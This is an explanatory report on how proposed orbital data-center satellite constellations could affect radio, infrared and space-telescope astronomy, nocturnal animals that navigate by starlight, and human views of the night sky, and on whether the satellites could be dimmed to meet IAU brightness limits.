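The telescope made 2,345 detections at about 300 frequencies. Three-quarters came from the Starlink satellites that connect directly to mobile phones. Electronics in another version of Starlink leaked radio waves at 2,700 MHz in 77 percent of observations. Several detections, including those at 2,700 MHz, were in bands allocated primarily to radio astronomy. The telescope detected nothing from Amazon's satellites in 338 observations, which suggests that satellites can be fairly quiet at these frequencies.

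The strongest signals were up to 100 billion times as bright as typical astronomical sources. A satellite transmitting that strongly can overload a receiver when it crosses the telescope's main beam, and astronomers then have to discard the data. Indermuehle forecast in 2024 that radio astronomers would lose about 15 percent of their data in the affected bands because of planned internet constellations.

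Starlink satellites also emit radio waves at much lower frequencies. *The Growing Impact of Unintended Starlink Broadband Emission on Radio Astronomy* (2025) reports intended and unintended emission between 73 and 235 MHz. SKA-Low, a huge array under construction in Australia, will search the same range for faint signals from hydrogen in the early universe. *Quiet Skies Report* (2025) shows satellites as streaks in a 10-second radio image of the whole sky, taken from California in a band that is not allocated to any satellite service.

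Radio observatories usually stand in remote places where hills block interference from towns, but they cannot block signals from a satellite overhead. Electronics on the ground must also meet limits on stray emissions, but no mandatory limits exist for spacecraft. Indermuehle and Lourenço argue that the international duty to avoid harmful interference already covers everything on board a satellite, including a data center. They acknowledge that others read the rules differently, and that there is no agreed way to measure stray emissions in orbit or enforce a limit.

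### What data centers would add

According to the FCC's notice, SpaceX's satellites would exchange data by laser and use radio signals for tracking and control. SpaceX calls its use of the Ka band (around 20 to 30 GHz) "limited" and promises to keep working with the National Science Foundation and the National Radio Astronomy Observatory to minimize the effects. Boley and colleagues describe the orbits in Blue Origin's filing but give no radio bands, so their description can't be used to compare the two companies' radio use.

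If SpaceX keeps to this plan, each data center might transmit less than an internet satellite. Radio leaks from its electronics are harder to predict. A data center consists largely of computers and power converters, and SpaceX's would handle about seven times as much power as a Starlink. Good shielding could keep the leaks from growing with the power. But even if each satellite leaked no more than a Starlink, a million of them would leak about 100 times as much as the present fleet.

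SpaceX now measures its satellites' stray emission in shielded chambers before launch. Indermuehle and Lourenço call its cooperation exemplary, but they report leaks in orbit that the ground tests had missed. A chamber cannot fully reproduce the conditions in space or the electrical behavior of unfolded solar arrays, and a 70-meter satellite would be even harder to test.

The arrays could also reflect radio signals sent from the ground. A telescope in Australia has detected the International Space Station from a reflected signal at 99.7 MHz, in the FM broadcast band. Boley and colleagues list such reflections as a possible problem but did not calculate how strong they would be.

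Laser links avoid the radio bands but could interfere with infrared telescopes. According to Marcy, satellite lasers use wavelengths of 1,064 and 1,550 nanometers, both of which some infrared telescopes observe. SpaceX says it has begun working with NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Rubin Observatory on ways to predict and avoid interference from its lasers.

### How much heat would each satellite give off?

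Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a satellite with 120 kilowatts of computing must radiate about 120 kilowatts. The power that a surface radiates is

P = εσAT⁴,

where A is its area, T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, compares the surface with a perfect emitter. For a radiator with two faces of 110 square meters, as in the model by Jangid and colleagues, and an emissivity of 0.9, the temperature comes to about 322 kelvins, or 49°C. Such a radiator shines most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometers, in the mid-infrared.

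The solar array would give off even more heat. It would absorb most of the 950 kilowatts of sunlight falling on it, turn a fraction into electricity and radiate the rest. While in sunlight, the whole satellite would therefore emit roughly 900 kilowatts of heat. The array would cool in the Earth's shadow, but the radiator would stay warm as long as the computers ran.

For infrared telescopes on the ground, bright streaks are a likelier problem than a brighter sky. Seen face-on from 1,000 km, the radiator would be roughly a thousand times as bright as the star Vega at 10 micrometers. Even if 100,000 satellites of 800 square meters were all face-on and 1,000 km away, they would cover only about one part in 80,000 of the sky, so their combined heat would add little to the glow of the air and the telescope at that wavelength.

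Boley and colleagues raised the issue of heat but did not model it. Borlaff, Marcum and colleagues (2026) modeled it for space telescopes in *SPHEREx confirms predictions for artificial satellite trail pollution in Low Earth Orbit*. They estimated that satellites of the sizes proposed for data centers would leave trails of magnitude 17 to 21 per square arcsecond in visible light and 12 to 17 in infrared. People checking images from SPHEREx, NASA's infrared survey telescope, could see trails as faint as about 24.7, so these much brighter trails would be obvious.

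Their model treats every satellite as a body at 280 kelvins. A radiator at 322 kelvins would be nearly four times as bright per unit area at 5 micrometers, the longest wavelength SPHEREx observes. The model may therefore underestimate the brightness of data centers' infrared trails.

### Antarctic observatories

Antarctica's dry air and months of darkness suit telescopes that study the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Scientific American reported that satellites could be especially disruptive there, where their rings never set. Boley and colleagues see a potential threat to optical, infrared and radio experiments, but they did not simulate any particular instrument.

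Astronomers are concerned because the temperature of the cosmic microwave background varies across the sky by only about a ten-thousandth of a degree. By a rough calculation, a warm satellite of 800 square meters, 1,500 km away, could raise the measured temperature by as much as one degree for less than a tenth of a second as it crossed a telescope beam one arcminute wide. Software could probably find and remove such a spike, but weaker signals that enter from the side of the beam would be harder to recognize.

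However, the South Pole would have some protection. Because terminator orbits do not pass directly over the poles, Starmind's ring satellites would never climb more than about 37 degrees above the horizon there, and Project Sunrise's would stay below 40 degrees. The satellites in Starmind's shell would never rise above the horizon. A telescope at the Pole pointing higher than 40 degrees would never have any of these satellites in its main beam. Stations nearer the coast would lack this protection because rings could pass overhead.

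### Telescopes in orbit

Many space telescopes fly at altitudes similar to the satellites'. In December 2025, NASA astronomers Borlaff, Marcum and Howell published a forecast in *Nature* of how satellites would affect these telescopes. They also describe it in *Low Earth orbit space telescopes are getting blocked by internet satellites*. The astronomers simulated thousands of observations by Hubble, SPHEREx and two planned telescopes, China's Xuntian and Europe's ARRAKIHS, increasing the number of satellites in steps up to one million. The simulated satellites reflected light from the Sun, Earth and Moon and gave off heat.

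Their main results are for 560,000 satellites, the total that companies and governments had proposed at the time. SpaceX has since applied for Starmind, which would nearly triple the number. In 2026, Borlaff and colleagues added SpaceX's million data centers and two other large constellations. The table gives the average number of trails per image, with the share of images affected in brackets.

| Telescope | 560,000 satellites, without Starmind | 1 million, with data centers | 1.84 million, with data centers |
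|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble | 2.1 (40%) | 9.5 (72%) | 17 (85%) |
| SPHEREx | 5.6 (96%) | 102 (100%) | 189 (100%) |
| ARRAKIHS | 3.2 (92%) | Not given | Not given |
| Xuntian | 92 (96%) | Not given | Not given |

The ARRAKIHS result was originally 69 trails per image. According to SPARKLES's *Simulations* (2026), the project's website, the telescope in the *Nature* study could point within 7.6 degrees of the Earth's edge, but the mission plans to keep it pointed at least 55.7 degrees away. Correcting this removed 95 percent of the trails, because a telescope pointed well away from the Earth misses most satellites at or below its own altitude.

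This also explains the large increase for SPHEREx, which looks away from the Earth from an altitude of about 700 km. The earlier model predicted only 8.7 trails per image even with a million satellites, because most internet satellites fly lower than SPHEREx. The new constellations include much higher orbits. Borlaff and colleagues give their altitudes as 1,000 to 21,500 km, but SpaceX's later list stops at about 1,000 km. A sixth of the satellites on that list would fly well below SPHEREx, so a forecast based on it might give fewer trails.

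Borlaff and colleagues tested their model by looking for trails in 6,000 randomly chosen SPHEREx images from May to September 2025. They found at least one trail in 73.3 percent of the images and an average of 2.18 per image. The original model had predicted 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.28. This is good evidence that the model works for the roughly 20,000 satellites and large pieces of debris then in orbit. The forecast for a million satellites depends on the model also working for 50 times as many objects, in different orbits.

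With a million satellites, trails would cover only about 5 percent of Hubble's field of view and 8 percent of SPHEREx's, up from less than 0.1 percent for each telescope with the number of satellites in 2025. SPHEREx reads its detectors every 1.5 seconds during an exposure, and its onboard software can stop recording in a pixel that suddenly brightens. This removes the core of a bright trail but leaves light along both edges.

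### Why protecting the ground can harm space telescopes

A solar array that squarely faces the Sun sends little diffuse light to people directly below it at sunset, but a space telescope pointing away from the Sun can see the array face-on. From 1,000 km away, 700 square meters of the array would shine at about magnitude 0.6, even if it reflected only 5 percent of the sunlight.

Mirror films have a similar drawback. Hainaut describes a coating for a satellite's underside that reflects sunlight away from the Earth, but that light continues into space, where it can reach a telescope in orbit.

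Borlaff and colleagues warn that darkening a satellite could make it hotter and therefore brighter in infrared. For example, a surface at 300 kelvins that reflects 20 percent of sunlight would warm by about 13 degrees if its reflectivity fell to 5 percent and nothing else changed. At 5 micrometers, it would become about 50 percent brighter.

### Stars blocked by dark satellites

A satellite can hide a star even when it reflects no light. Marcy warned that arrays 4 km wide would make stars and planets disappear for several seconds at a time. That estimate seems too long, because a 4-km array moving at 7.6 km per second would pass in front of a star in about half a second.

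The satellites in SpaceX's filing are far smaller. A 70-meter-long satellite would hide a star for about a hundredth of a second, too briefly for anyone to notice. With 100,000 satellites in orbit, the chance that one was blocking a particular star at any moment would be at most about 1 in 80,000. Only instruments that record very rapid changes in starlight would be likely to detect the effect.

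## What is known about effects on wildlife and people?

Biologists have shown in experiments that some nocturnal animals steer by the stars, and that city light can disorient at least one of these species. None of the experiments exposed animals to satellites, so harm from satellites is plausible but has not been demonstrated. The effect on people is easier to predict because much of it is the change in what they would see.

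### What critics have claimed

Scientific American warned in August that orbital data centers could disrupt "fragile ecosystems." The article supports this with a comment from an astronomer and one sentence about animals that need dark skies, but cites no biological study.

A month earlier, DarkSky International, Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility had asked the FCC to review all the orbital data center applications together before licensing any. Their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026) notes that a third of vertebrates and most invertebrates are nocturnal. It lists harms that researchers have linked to artificial light, including exhaustion in migrating birds, disturbance to bats, declines in insects and a loss of up to 43 percent of plant diversity. Those findings concern artificial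 light at night in general, not satellites.

In the petition it filed, the legal organization Earthjustice asked the FCC to study "potentially significant impacts." It went further in its press release, *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*, which lists harm to wildlife from light pollution among the "known" effects of satellites. Gohd (2026) wrote in *'Reckless' space-based data centers lack environmental review, drawing criticism* that the effects on wildlife "would doubtless grow" with a million more satellites. Her examples are bats that miss their insect prey and mountain lions that stop roaming normally at night, which also come from light pollution in general.

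In a March comment to the FCC, the Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) argued that the combined light of a million satellites could transform the sky even if each one were faint. The comment gives no figure for that light and no evidence about animals.

### Animals that steer by the stars

The African dung beetle *Scarabaeus satyrus* rolls its ball of dung from the pile in a straight line, which gets it away from rivals quickly. For *Dung Beetles Use the Milky Way for Orientation*, Dacke, Baird and colleagues (2013) released beetles in the middle of a round arena two meters wide, whose walls hid everything but the sky. They timed how long each beetle took to reach the edge, since a crooked path takes longer. Then they moved the arena into the Johannesburg planetarium, where they could choose which stars to show.

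| What the beetles could see | Average time to reach the edge (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Outdoors, full Moon | 21 |
| Outdoors, stars but no Moon | 40 |
| Outdoors, overcast | 117 |
| Planetarium, full starry sky | 43 |
| Planetarium, Milky Way only | 53 |
| Planetarium, dim stars only | 65 |
| Planetarium, 18 brightest stars only | 81 |
| Planetarium, darkness | 121 |

Each group had only 6 to 13 beetles, but the pattern is clear. The beetles did about as well with the Milky Way alone as with the whole sky, and much worse with only the brightest stars. They were following a band of light rather than a single star. James Foster, a biologist who studies them, told Discover's *From Songbirds to Dung Beetles, These Animals Can Navigate by Starlight* that a starry sky would look "completely blurry" to an insect.

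Each spring, billions of Bogong moths fly up to 1,000 km to caves in the Australian Alps that they have never visited, and in autumn they fly back. *Bogong moths use a stellar compass for long-distance navigation at night* (Dreyer, Adden and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on migrating moths tethered in a flight simulator. The researchers canceled the Earth's magnetic field with electric coils and projected a natural night sky overhead. Moths caught in spring flew roughly south and those caught in autumn flew roughly north, as they do in the wild. The moths reversed direction when the researchers turned the sky by 180 degrees, and they had no common heading when the stars were scattered at random.

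The moths can also navigate without the stars, since 44 moths tested outdoors under heavy cloud still headed north, presumably by sensing the magnetic field. According to Dreyer and colleagues, night-migrating songbirds have a star compass and a magnetic compass too, and they tell north from south by finding the point around which the stars turn. National Geographic's *Dung beetles watch the galaxy* describes how indigo buntings in planetariums flew away from the North Star when heading south for the winter.

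Other animals may follow single stars. National Geographic reported that two trained harbor seals learned to swim toward a particular star in a projected sky. This doesn't prove that wild seals do so.

### How city light disorients beetles

Foster, Tocco and colleagues (2021), in *Light pollution forces a change in dung beetle orientation behavior*, tested the same species of beetle under light-polluted skies. They compared a site in rural Limpopo province with a university campus in inner Johannesburg (The Conversation, *Skyglow forces dung beetles in the city to abandon the Milky Way*). At both sites they watched beetles under moonlit, starlit and overcast skies and measured the visible cues with a calibrated camera. In the city, skyglow hid or weakened the cues in the sky, and the beetles steered by lights on the ground instead, according to the team's summary in *AVA Virtual Spring Meeting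 29th March 2021* (2021).

Beetles that saw a light-polluted sky but no brightly lit buildings were "completely disoriented," Foster said in a University of Würzburg statement. This result is the most relevant to satellites, which would brighten the sky without giving animals a fixed light to steer by.

Some animals respond to the Moon or to uneven skyglow. Sand hoppers, small crustaceans that use the Moon to find their way along beaches, follow an artificial moon in the laboratory, according to a review, *The impact of artificial light at night on nocturnal insects*. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* that differences in skyglow across the sky affect the direction fall armyworm moths take. Satellite rings low in the west after sunset would also make one side of the sky brighter.

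### Would satellites be bright enough?

The beetle study compared an inner city with a dark rural site, so it doesn't show the lowest level of skyglow that causes problems. Inner-city skies are typically tens of times as bright as natural ones. Predicted increases in sky brightness from the data centers range from about 0.1 percent to more than tenfold. Hainaut calls a sky three to four times as bright as a natural one "semi-suburban."

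For insects, the higher predictions are more relevant, because an insect's eye would blur most of the satellites into the background.

At the worst hour, 100,000 satellites of magnitude 6 would add about as much light as the dark sky already gives. If the Milky Way started out twice as bright as the sky beside it and the added light were spread evenly, it would still be a clear band, 1.5 times as bright as its surroundings. In the sphere model used by Boley and colleagues, the added light would be at least 20 times that of the dark sky. The Milky Way would then be only about 5 percent brighter than its surroundings, and a beetle might lose sight of it, as it does in a city. Outside the polar regions, the brightening would last for only part of the evening and morning.

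Those 100,000 satellites of magnitude 6 would together give about 1/300 as much light as the full Moon. Under the sphere model they would give about a fifteenth, a little less than a half Moon does. Nocturnal animals already live with that much moonlight on many nights, but the satellites would return every dusk and dawn, including on the dark evenings around new Moon.

### Would moving points or rings mislead a star compass?

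A satellite can cross half a degree of sky per second, more than 100 times as fast as the stars appear to move. Animals that track the slow rotation of the stars might therefore be able to ignore satellites, but the beetle and moth experiments did not test this because their skies had no moving points of light. Foster told Lund University that "we still know very little" about how nocturnal animals interpret the night sky.

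A dense ring is more likely to cause confusion because it would be a band of light, like the Milky Way. Dreyer and colleagues recorded from 28 cells in moths' brains that responded as the projected sky turned. They tested a few of these cells with a single bar of light in place of the stars, and nearly all of those responded much as they had to the stars. So an artificial band can activate part of the moth's compass, but these recordings don't show whether it could turn a flying moth off course.

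The ring would also move differently from the Milky Way. Near the equator, it would sink from overhead to the horizon in about two hours, while a star takes six. That would hardly matter to a beetle, which needs a landmark for only about a minute and might roll just as straight if it steered by the ring. The biologist Lars Chittka asked in National Geographic whether the beetles use anything that stays in place for long enough. But a moth that kept a constant angle to the ring all evening would drift off course unless its magnetic sense corrected the error.

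Timing would limit moths' exposure to Starmind's rings. Dreyer and colleagues tested 95 moths outdoors in late March, about two hours after sunset and again three hours later, and the moths headed north both times. On such a night, the rings would be low in the west during the first test and no longer visible by the second.

Researchers could test the effect directly in the moth simulator by adding a ring and moving points to the projected stars and seeing whether the moths change direction, first without the magnetic field and then with it. If the moths changed direction only when the field was absent, most migrating moths would probably be safe. Dung beetles seem to have no backup like the magnetic field, since they lose their way under cloud.

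### Amateur astronomers and visitors to dark places

Amateur astronomers would see many satellites that are too faint for the naked eye. At the early-night satellite density in Hainaut's model, a satellite would cross a one-degree-wide telescope view every two to four seconds. Dimming the satellites to the IAU limit would not prevent this, because even a small telescope shows objects much fainter than magnitude 8. Photographers can use software to combine many exposures and remove the streaks, but people looking through an eyepiece cannot.

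The petition also describes a loss to people who visit wild places for solitude and an escape from technology. DarkSky International has certified 34 US National Park Service units as dark-sky parks. Economists projected that dark-sky tourism would bring $5.8 billion in visitor spending to the Colorado Plateau during the 2020s. In a survey connected with one Colorado park, almost half of visitors said they might come less often if the night sky deteriorated. The survey did not measure whether visits actually fell, and the same satellites would be visible everywhere else those visitors might go.

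The petition's health warnings are harder to support. The petition cites evidence that light at night can disrupt sleep and may raise the risk of cancer. But even under the sphere model, the satellites would give far less light than the full Moon, and a typical lit street is tens of times brighter than moonlight.

### Indigenous sky traditions

Pacific Islanders have long crossed the ocean without instruments using a method called wayfinding. The navigator memorizes a "star compass," a map of the horizon showing where particular stars rise and set. The petition argues that satellites could hide these stars, and that the night sky is sacred to Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander communities.

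The practical risk to wayfinding would be greatest after dusk in the west and before dawn in the east, where the rings would be close to the horizon. Hawaii also lies under Starmind's 30-degree shell. In the middle of the night, most of the satellites would be dark. A trained navigator could tell a moving satellite from a star, but finding one star among thousands of moving lights would be harder. The petition includes no test of wayfinding under such a sky, though its argument about a sacred landscape doesn't depend on one.

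Harm to animals could also affect human traditions. According to *The visual system of a nocturnal long-distance migrant, the Australian Bogong moth*, Aboriginal peoples gathered in the Australian mountains each summer for thousands of years to feast on Bogong moths, and the moth became part of their art and identity.

### The far north and the cities

People in the far north would be exposed longest, because part of a ring would never set there. Boley and colleagues expect that people there could see it all night, even near the equinoxes. In midwinter at the latitude of Inuvik, the Sun is only just below the horizon at midday, so the sky would be too bright for most satellites to show for about five hours a day and dark enough for the other 19.

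City dwellers would see the greatest relative change in the night sky. Where light pollution hides everything fainter than magnitude 3, visible Starmind satellites would outnumber visible stars by more than a thousand to one on a winter evening, according to the sphere model. Boley and colleagues describe this as artificial patterns replacing the natural ones that city light has erased.

City dwellers would also benefit most from dimming. If the satellites were five magnitudes fainter than in the sphere model, people in cities would see them only during glints.

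Light from the ground is already a much larger problem than light from satellites. It affects nearly half of the world's land, according to *The diversity of lepidopteran spatial orientation strategies*, a review of how moths and butterflies navigate. Satellites would make little difference to people who already see only a few dozen stars, unless they leave the city to find a dark sky.

### The environmental case for moving data centers to orbit

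According to the Center for Space Environmentalism, SpaceX told the FCC that putting data centers in orbit is the "most environmentally responsible choice" because it would save water and energy on the ground. The savings could be large because, judging by power use, Starmind at full size would do several times as much computing as all American data centers did in 2023. Building that capacity on the ground, along with the power plants to run it, could also harm wildlife.

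The Center for Space Environmentalism calls this a "false trade-off" that moves pollution into the upper atmosphere. If each satellite lasted five years, a million satellites would need about 200,000 replacements a year. If each weighed three metric tons, about 600,000 metric tons of old satellites would fall back into the atmosphere every year. The group cites research from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration that found aluminum oxide from burning satellites could rival the natural supply from meteoroids by 2040 and change temperatures in the stratosphere by 1.5°C. Boley and colleagues expect a million-satellite constellation to deposit far more metal than anyone has yet modeled.

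The saving also depends on whether orbital data centers replace ones on the ground or add to them. If demand for computing keeps growing, companies may build both. Boley told Scientific American that moving to space would not remove the causes of the strain on Earth's resources and would create new problems. A fair comparison would count the land, water, emissions and light pollution involved in providing the same amount of computing on the ground and in orbit. The petition asked the FCC to compare alternatives, including a system of at most a few hundred satellites.

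## Can each satellite be made dim enough?

The methods SpaceX has used so far probably can't dim each satellite enough to meet the IAU brightness limit, although they could bring the satellites much closer to it than in the worst predictions. An undimmed data-center satellite 1,000 km up would be about 550 times brighter than the limit. SpaceX has cut the light from each square meter of its Starlink satellites by a factor of about 14. A data-center satellite dimmed equally well would still be roughly 10 to 40 times too bright.

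The factor of 550 shrinks with altitude, so higher satellites come closer to complying. For the same sphere, the factor is about 1,000 at an altitude of 550 km, where SpaceX plans to start launching, and about 300 at 1,800 km, the highest altitude planned for Project Sunrise.

### How each method works and what it costs

Dark materials absorb sunlight instead of reflecting it. Replacing a white coating that reflects 90 percent of sunlight with a black one that reflects 5 percent cuts the surface's reflected light by 94 percent, or about three magnitudes. SpaceX's slides *Toward Keeping Skies Dark and Quiet* (2025) list black paint and pigmented solar arrays among the company's methods for dimming satellites. The absorbed light heats the satellite, so its design must also tolerate higher temperatures.

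That drawback matters most for the radiators. Black paint can radiate heat as well as white paint does, but it absorbs far more sunlight. If the 110-square-meter radiator face in the model by Jangid and colleagues were black and faced the Sun, it would absorb about 140 kilowatts, roughly a third of the heat from the model's 400-kilowatt computers. If it were tipped only 5 degrees into the sunlight, it would absorb about 12 kilowatts, which the satellite could probably handle.

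A radiator tipped only 5 degrees from edge-on to the Sun would still be too bright. Seen face-on from 1,000 km away, it would shine at about magnitude 2.3 if white and 5.4 if black, while the limit at that altitude is about 7.6 (higher magnitudes are fainter). A black radiator would have to stay within about 0.6 degrees of edge-on to comply. A better solution is to keep the radiator in the shadow of the solar array. Boley and colleagues note that one side of a satellite in a terminator orbit could stay in shadow, which would also help with cooling.

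In 2020, SpaceX fitted Starlink satellites with visors that kept sunlight off the underside of the body. It left them off the next model because they interfered with laser communications, according to *Secular Brightness Trends of Starlink and OneWeb Satellites* (Mallama, 2026). Data-center satellites would have the same problem, since SpaceX told the FCC that they would communicate almost entirely by laser. Their designers would need shades that don't block the lasers.

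Mirror film reflects light away from the ground, so it heats the satellite less than black paint does. Teslarati reported that SpaceX was investing in mirror-like surfaces for Starlink. The film works well on a flat, level underside. Sunlight can reach the underside only from below, after passing the edge of the Earth. The mirror reflects it back down at the same angle on the other side, so it misses the Earth there too. But if the satellite tilts one degree, the beam turns two degrees and may hit the ground. The film also has to stay smooth, because dust and wrinkles scatter light in all directions.

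A solar array can't use this trick because it has to absorb sunlight, but it can turn. On a midwinter evening at latitude 30 degrees, the Sun is 11 degrees below the horizon when the rings are overhead, so people below see the front of a Sun-facing array at a shallow angle. If a 700-square-meter array diffusely reflected 5 percent of the light, it would shine at about magnitude 2.6 from 1,000 km. A real array would be fainter, because smooth solar cells send most of their reflected light back toward the Sun.

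Turning the array 11 degrees away from the ground would hide its front from those people and reduce its power by only 2 percent. A satellite farther over the night side would have to turn its array more, and a 30-degree turn would reduce power by 13 percent. To hide the front from everyone on the ground who can see the satellite, the array would have to turn at least 60 degrees and would lose at least half its power. SpaceX could make up for this with a larger array, but that would add weight and another reflecting surface.

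Starlinks turn their arrays and bodies as they approach the terminator, according to the SpaceX slides. They cross it only twice per orbit, so they lose power only briefly. The satellites in Starmind's terminator rings would always be near it, so they would have to give up some power permanently. The other half of the listed fleet, in the 30-degree shells, could use the Starlink method unchanged.

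Operators could also steer glints away from observatories. For a satellite 1,000 km up, turning a flat surface by one degree moves its reflection about 35 km across the ground, enough to miss an observatory. Jangid and colleagues think this could prevent a meaningful fraction of the brightest streaks at the Rubin Observatory, but they say it would work for only one operator and one observatory at a time, and the light could land on another telescope. Steering glints also would not reduce the satellite's diffuse light.

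Small parts can make an otherwise dim satellite too bright. Marcy points out that even when an array faces the Sun, its struts, joints and tilted parts scatter light in all directions. To meet the limit at 1,000 km, the whole satellite can reflect no more light than a black sphere with a cross-section of about 6 square meters, which is less than 1 percent of the satellite's 800 square meters.

### Starlink's record

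*Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness Established by the IAU* (Mallama and Cole, 2025) collects measurements of every main Starlink model. The table gives average magnitudes, first as seen from the ground and then adjusted to a distance of 1,000 km. The last row gives Eutelsat's OneWeb satellites for comparison.

| Satellite | Altitude (km) | Magnitude as seen | Magnitude at 1,000 km | IAU limit |
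|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink V1.0 | 550 | 5.05 | 5.89 | 7.0 |
| Starlink VisorSat | 550 | 6.43 | 7.21 | 7.0 |
| Starlink V1.5 | 550 | 5.67 | 6.34 | 7.0 |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 550 | 6.36 | 7.22 | 7.0 |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 485 | 6.24 | 7.15 | 7.0 |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 450 | 5.97 | 7.15 | 7.0 |
| Starlink Direct-to-Cell | 350 | 5.16 | 6.47 | 7.0 |
| OneWeb | 1,200 | 7.85 | 7.05 | 7.85 |

The visors cut the light by a factor of 3.4. SpaceX lost most of that improvement when it removed them for V1.5, then regained it with the V2 Mini. The Mini is the best evidence of how much SpaceX can dim a satellite. It is more than four times as large as the first model but reflects 3.4 times less light at the same distance, or about 14 times less per square meter.

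Every Starlink model is, on average, brighter than the limit. The Mini is about 1.8 times too bright at 550 km, and it looks brighter in lower orbits because it is closer. The Direct-to-Cell satellites, which connect to ordinary mobile phones, are more than five times too bright. Rayworth and colleagues found that they are almost as bright as the first Starlinks, so newer models are not always dimmer.

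Rayworth and colleagues found in a camera survey in late 2024 that Starlinks exceeded the limit on about a quarter of the passes that the cameras could have seen. This share, which looks much better than the averages in the table, is probably an underestimate. The cameras recorded satellites reliably only down to about magnitude 6.15, so they would have missed many that were fainter than this but still brighter than 7. OneWeb satellites exceeded the limit on about 6 percent of possible passes, and China's Guowang satellites on more than half.

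OneWeb's satellites come close to the brightness limit with existing technology. Their altitude only partly explains this, since Rayworth and colleagues found that Globalstar and Gonets satellites look much brighter from similar or greater heights. But a OneWeb satellite is far smaller than an orbital data center would be.

A satellite's brightness can also change with age. Mallama analyzed 317,224 measurements of 34 VisorSats and found that the satellites brightened by about 0.12 magnitude a year between 2021 and 2026, or 0.6 magnitude in all. OneWeb satellites faded by 0.4 magnitude over the same period. Nobody knows why, even after inquiries to both companies. If data centers brightened as VisorSats did, one that just met the limit at launch would be about 1.7 times as bright as the limit allows by the end of a five-year life.

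Large satellites can improve quickly, too. *BlueBird 6 is Fainter than Block 1 Satellites* reports that AST SpaceMobile's new phone satellite, BlueBird 6, is unexpectedly 0.55 magnitude fainter than the company's earlier model, despite being about 3.5 times as large. Each square meter gives only 17 percent as much light. Despite this improvement, the satellite is still nearly 20 times brighter than the limit on average.

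### How far short would a data center fall?

The next table compares different estimates of a SpaceX satellite's brightness with the limit of about 7.6 at 1,000 km. The first three rows are for a satellite at that distance. The last two come from the surface-by-surface model and cover a range of distances.

| Estimate | Magnitude | Times too bright |
|---|---|---|
| Undimmed sphere | 0.8 | 550 |
| Sphere with Starlink's dimming per square meter | 3.6 | 40 |
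| Measured V2 Mini, scaled up to a 700-square-meter array | 5.2 | 10 |
| Typical satellite in the model by Jangid and colleagues | 6 | 5 |
| Bright reflections in the same model | 2 to 4 | 30 to 180 |

The second and third rows assume the same dimming but differ by a factor of four because the sphere is about four times as bright for its size as the average V1.0 satellite in the measurements. The third row is the better guide to typical brightness because it is based on observations of the Mini, though it assumes that SpaceX can dim a data center as well as it dims a Mini. If the satellites had an area of 1,500 square meters instead of 800, the numbers in the first three rows would nearly double.

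With both satellites 1,000 km away, the data center would have to be 0.4 magnitude fainter than a Mini, despite having nearly seven times the solar array. It would even have to be fainter than a OneWeb satellite. Dimming it would be easier in one respect, because a data center that communicates by laser would not need the large, flat antennas that Rayworth and colleagues suspect cause many of Starlink's glints.

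A further tenfold reduction may be possible if the radiators stay shaded and the arrays turn slightly away from the ground. A single redesign cut BlueBird 6's brightness per square meter by a factor of six. Meeting the limit in every position is much harder, because one tilted panel can cancel the gains from all the other measures. Darker coatings would not solve this problem. Rayworth and colleagues note that darkening acts mainly on diffuse light, while glints depend on how the operator shapes and points the large flat surfaces.

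### What the companies have promised

In a filing to the FCC on 16 March 2026, SpaceX called brightness mitigation "a core design criterion," meaning that engineers would build it into the satellite from the start. The company said it was testing ways to shade and turn the body, radiators and arrays, and refining computer models of how each surface reflects light. Its goal was to keep the satellites fainter than magnitude 7 in operation. It also argued that the FCC had no authority to regulate brightness, which made the goal voluntary.

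The filing also lists measures such as using fewer orbital planes and choosing inclinations that keep the spacing between shells steady. These could make the satellites' positions more predictable, but they would not make any individual satellite dimmer.

A week later the American Astronomical Society (2026) replied that the magnitude 7 target would probably keep "a modest number of objects" from doing lasting damage to telescopes' work, but was never meant to make hundreds of thousands of satellites harmless. Telescopes detect objects far fainter than any satellite is likely to be, so each satellite would still leave a streak. The society added that most of SpaceX's current satellites miss the target and that the company had published no results from its computer models.

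In Hainaut's simulations, with about 60,000 internet satellites at magnitude 7, a telescope would lose a fraction of a percent of its field of view in the sunlit parts of the sky, which he calls "non-zero but manageable." With a million data centers of the same magnitude, one of the cameras on the Very Large Telescope would lose 6 to 16 percent early in the night. The orbits differ in the two cases, but most of the increase comes from the number of satellites.

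SpaceX's goal is also looser than the IAU limit because the filing gives magnitude 7 without adjusting for altitude. A satellite at 1,000 km that just met the goal would be 1.8 times as bright as the IAU limit allows.

SpaceX's May letter added no brightness figure, so magnitude 7 remains a goal with no published calculations showing how the company would reach it. Blue Origin had publicized no dimming measures by August. Its task could be just as hard, because its highest satellites face a stricter limit and may be larger.

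None of these methods would hide the satellites from infrared telescopes. The American Astronomical Society told the FCC that it is "physically impossible" to make hot objects faint at those wavelengths. SpaceX has offered to work with the National Science Foundation on infrared guidelines, but none exist yet.

### Satellites outside normal operation

The IAU limit applies to satellites in operational orbit, according to the *Call to Protect the Dark and Quiet Sky from Harmful Interference* (2024), and SpaceX's goal is for "operational brightness." Neither covers satellites that are climbing, coming down or out of control.

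Boley and colleagues expect 7 percent of satellites to be climbing or descending at any time, and SpaceX's figures for Starlink give a similar share. SpaceX told the FCC in March that a new Starlink spends up to three days in checks and then about 16 days climbing, and its May letter implies that the descent takes about three months. Together, these phases make up 6 percent of a five-year life. Data centers bound for 1,000 km could take longer.

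In a fleet of a million, 7 percent is 70,000 satellites, about seven times as many as Starlink has now. If these were undimmed and spread across the sky like the rest, about 4,600 of them would be brighter than magnitude 5 at the worst hour at latitude 30 degrees. That is ten times the number of stars that bright. SpaceX could meet its goal for every operating satellite and still leave thousands of others visible in the evening sky.

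Satellites tend to be bright while they climb to their operating orbits. Rayworth and colleagues describe this stage as a major source of bright events, although their survey mostly missed it because public orbit data are often unavailable just after launch. SpaceX already turns Starlink's solar arrays to dim the satellites during the climb. A data center could turn its array farther then than in normal operation, because it would not need to run its computers.

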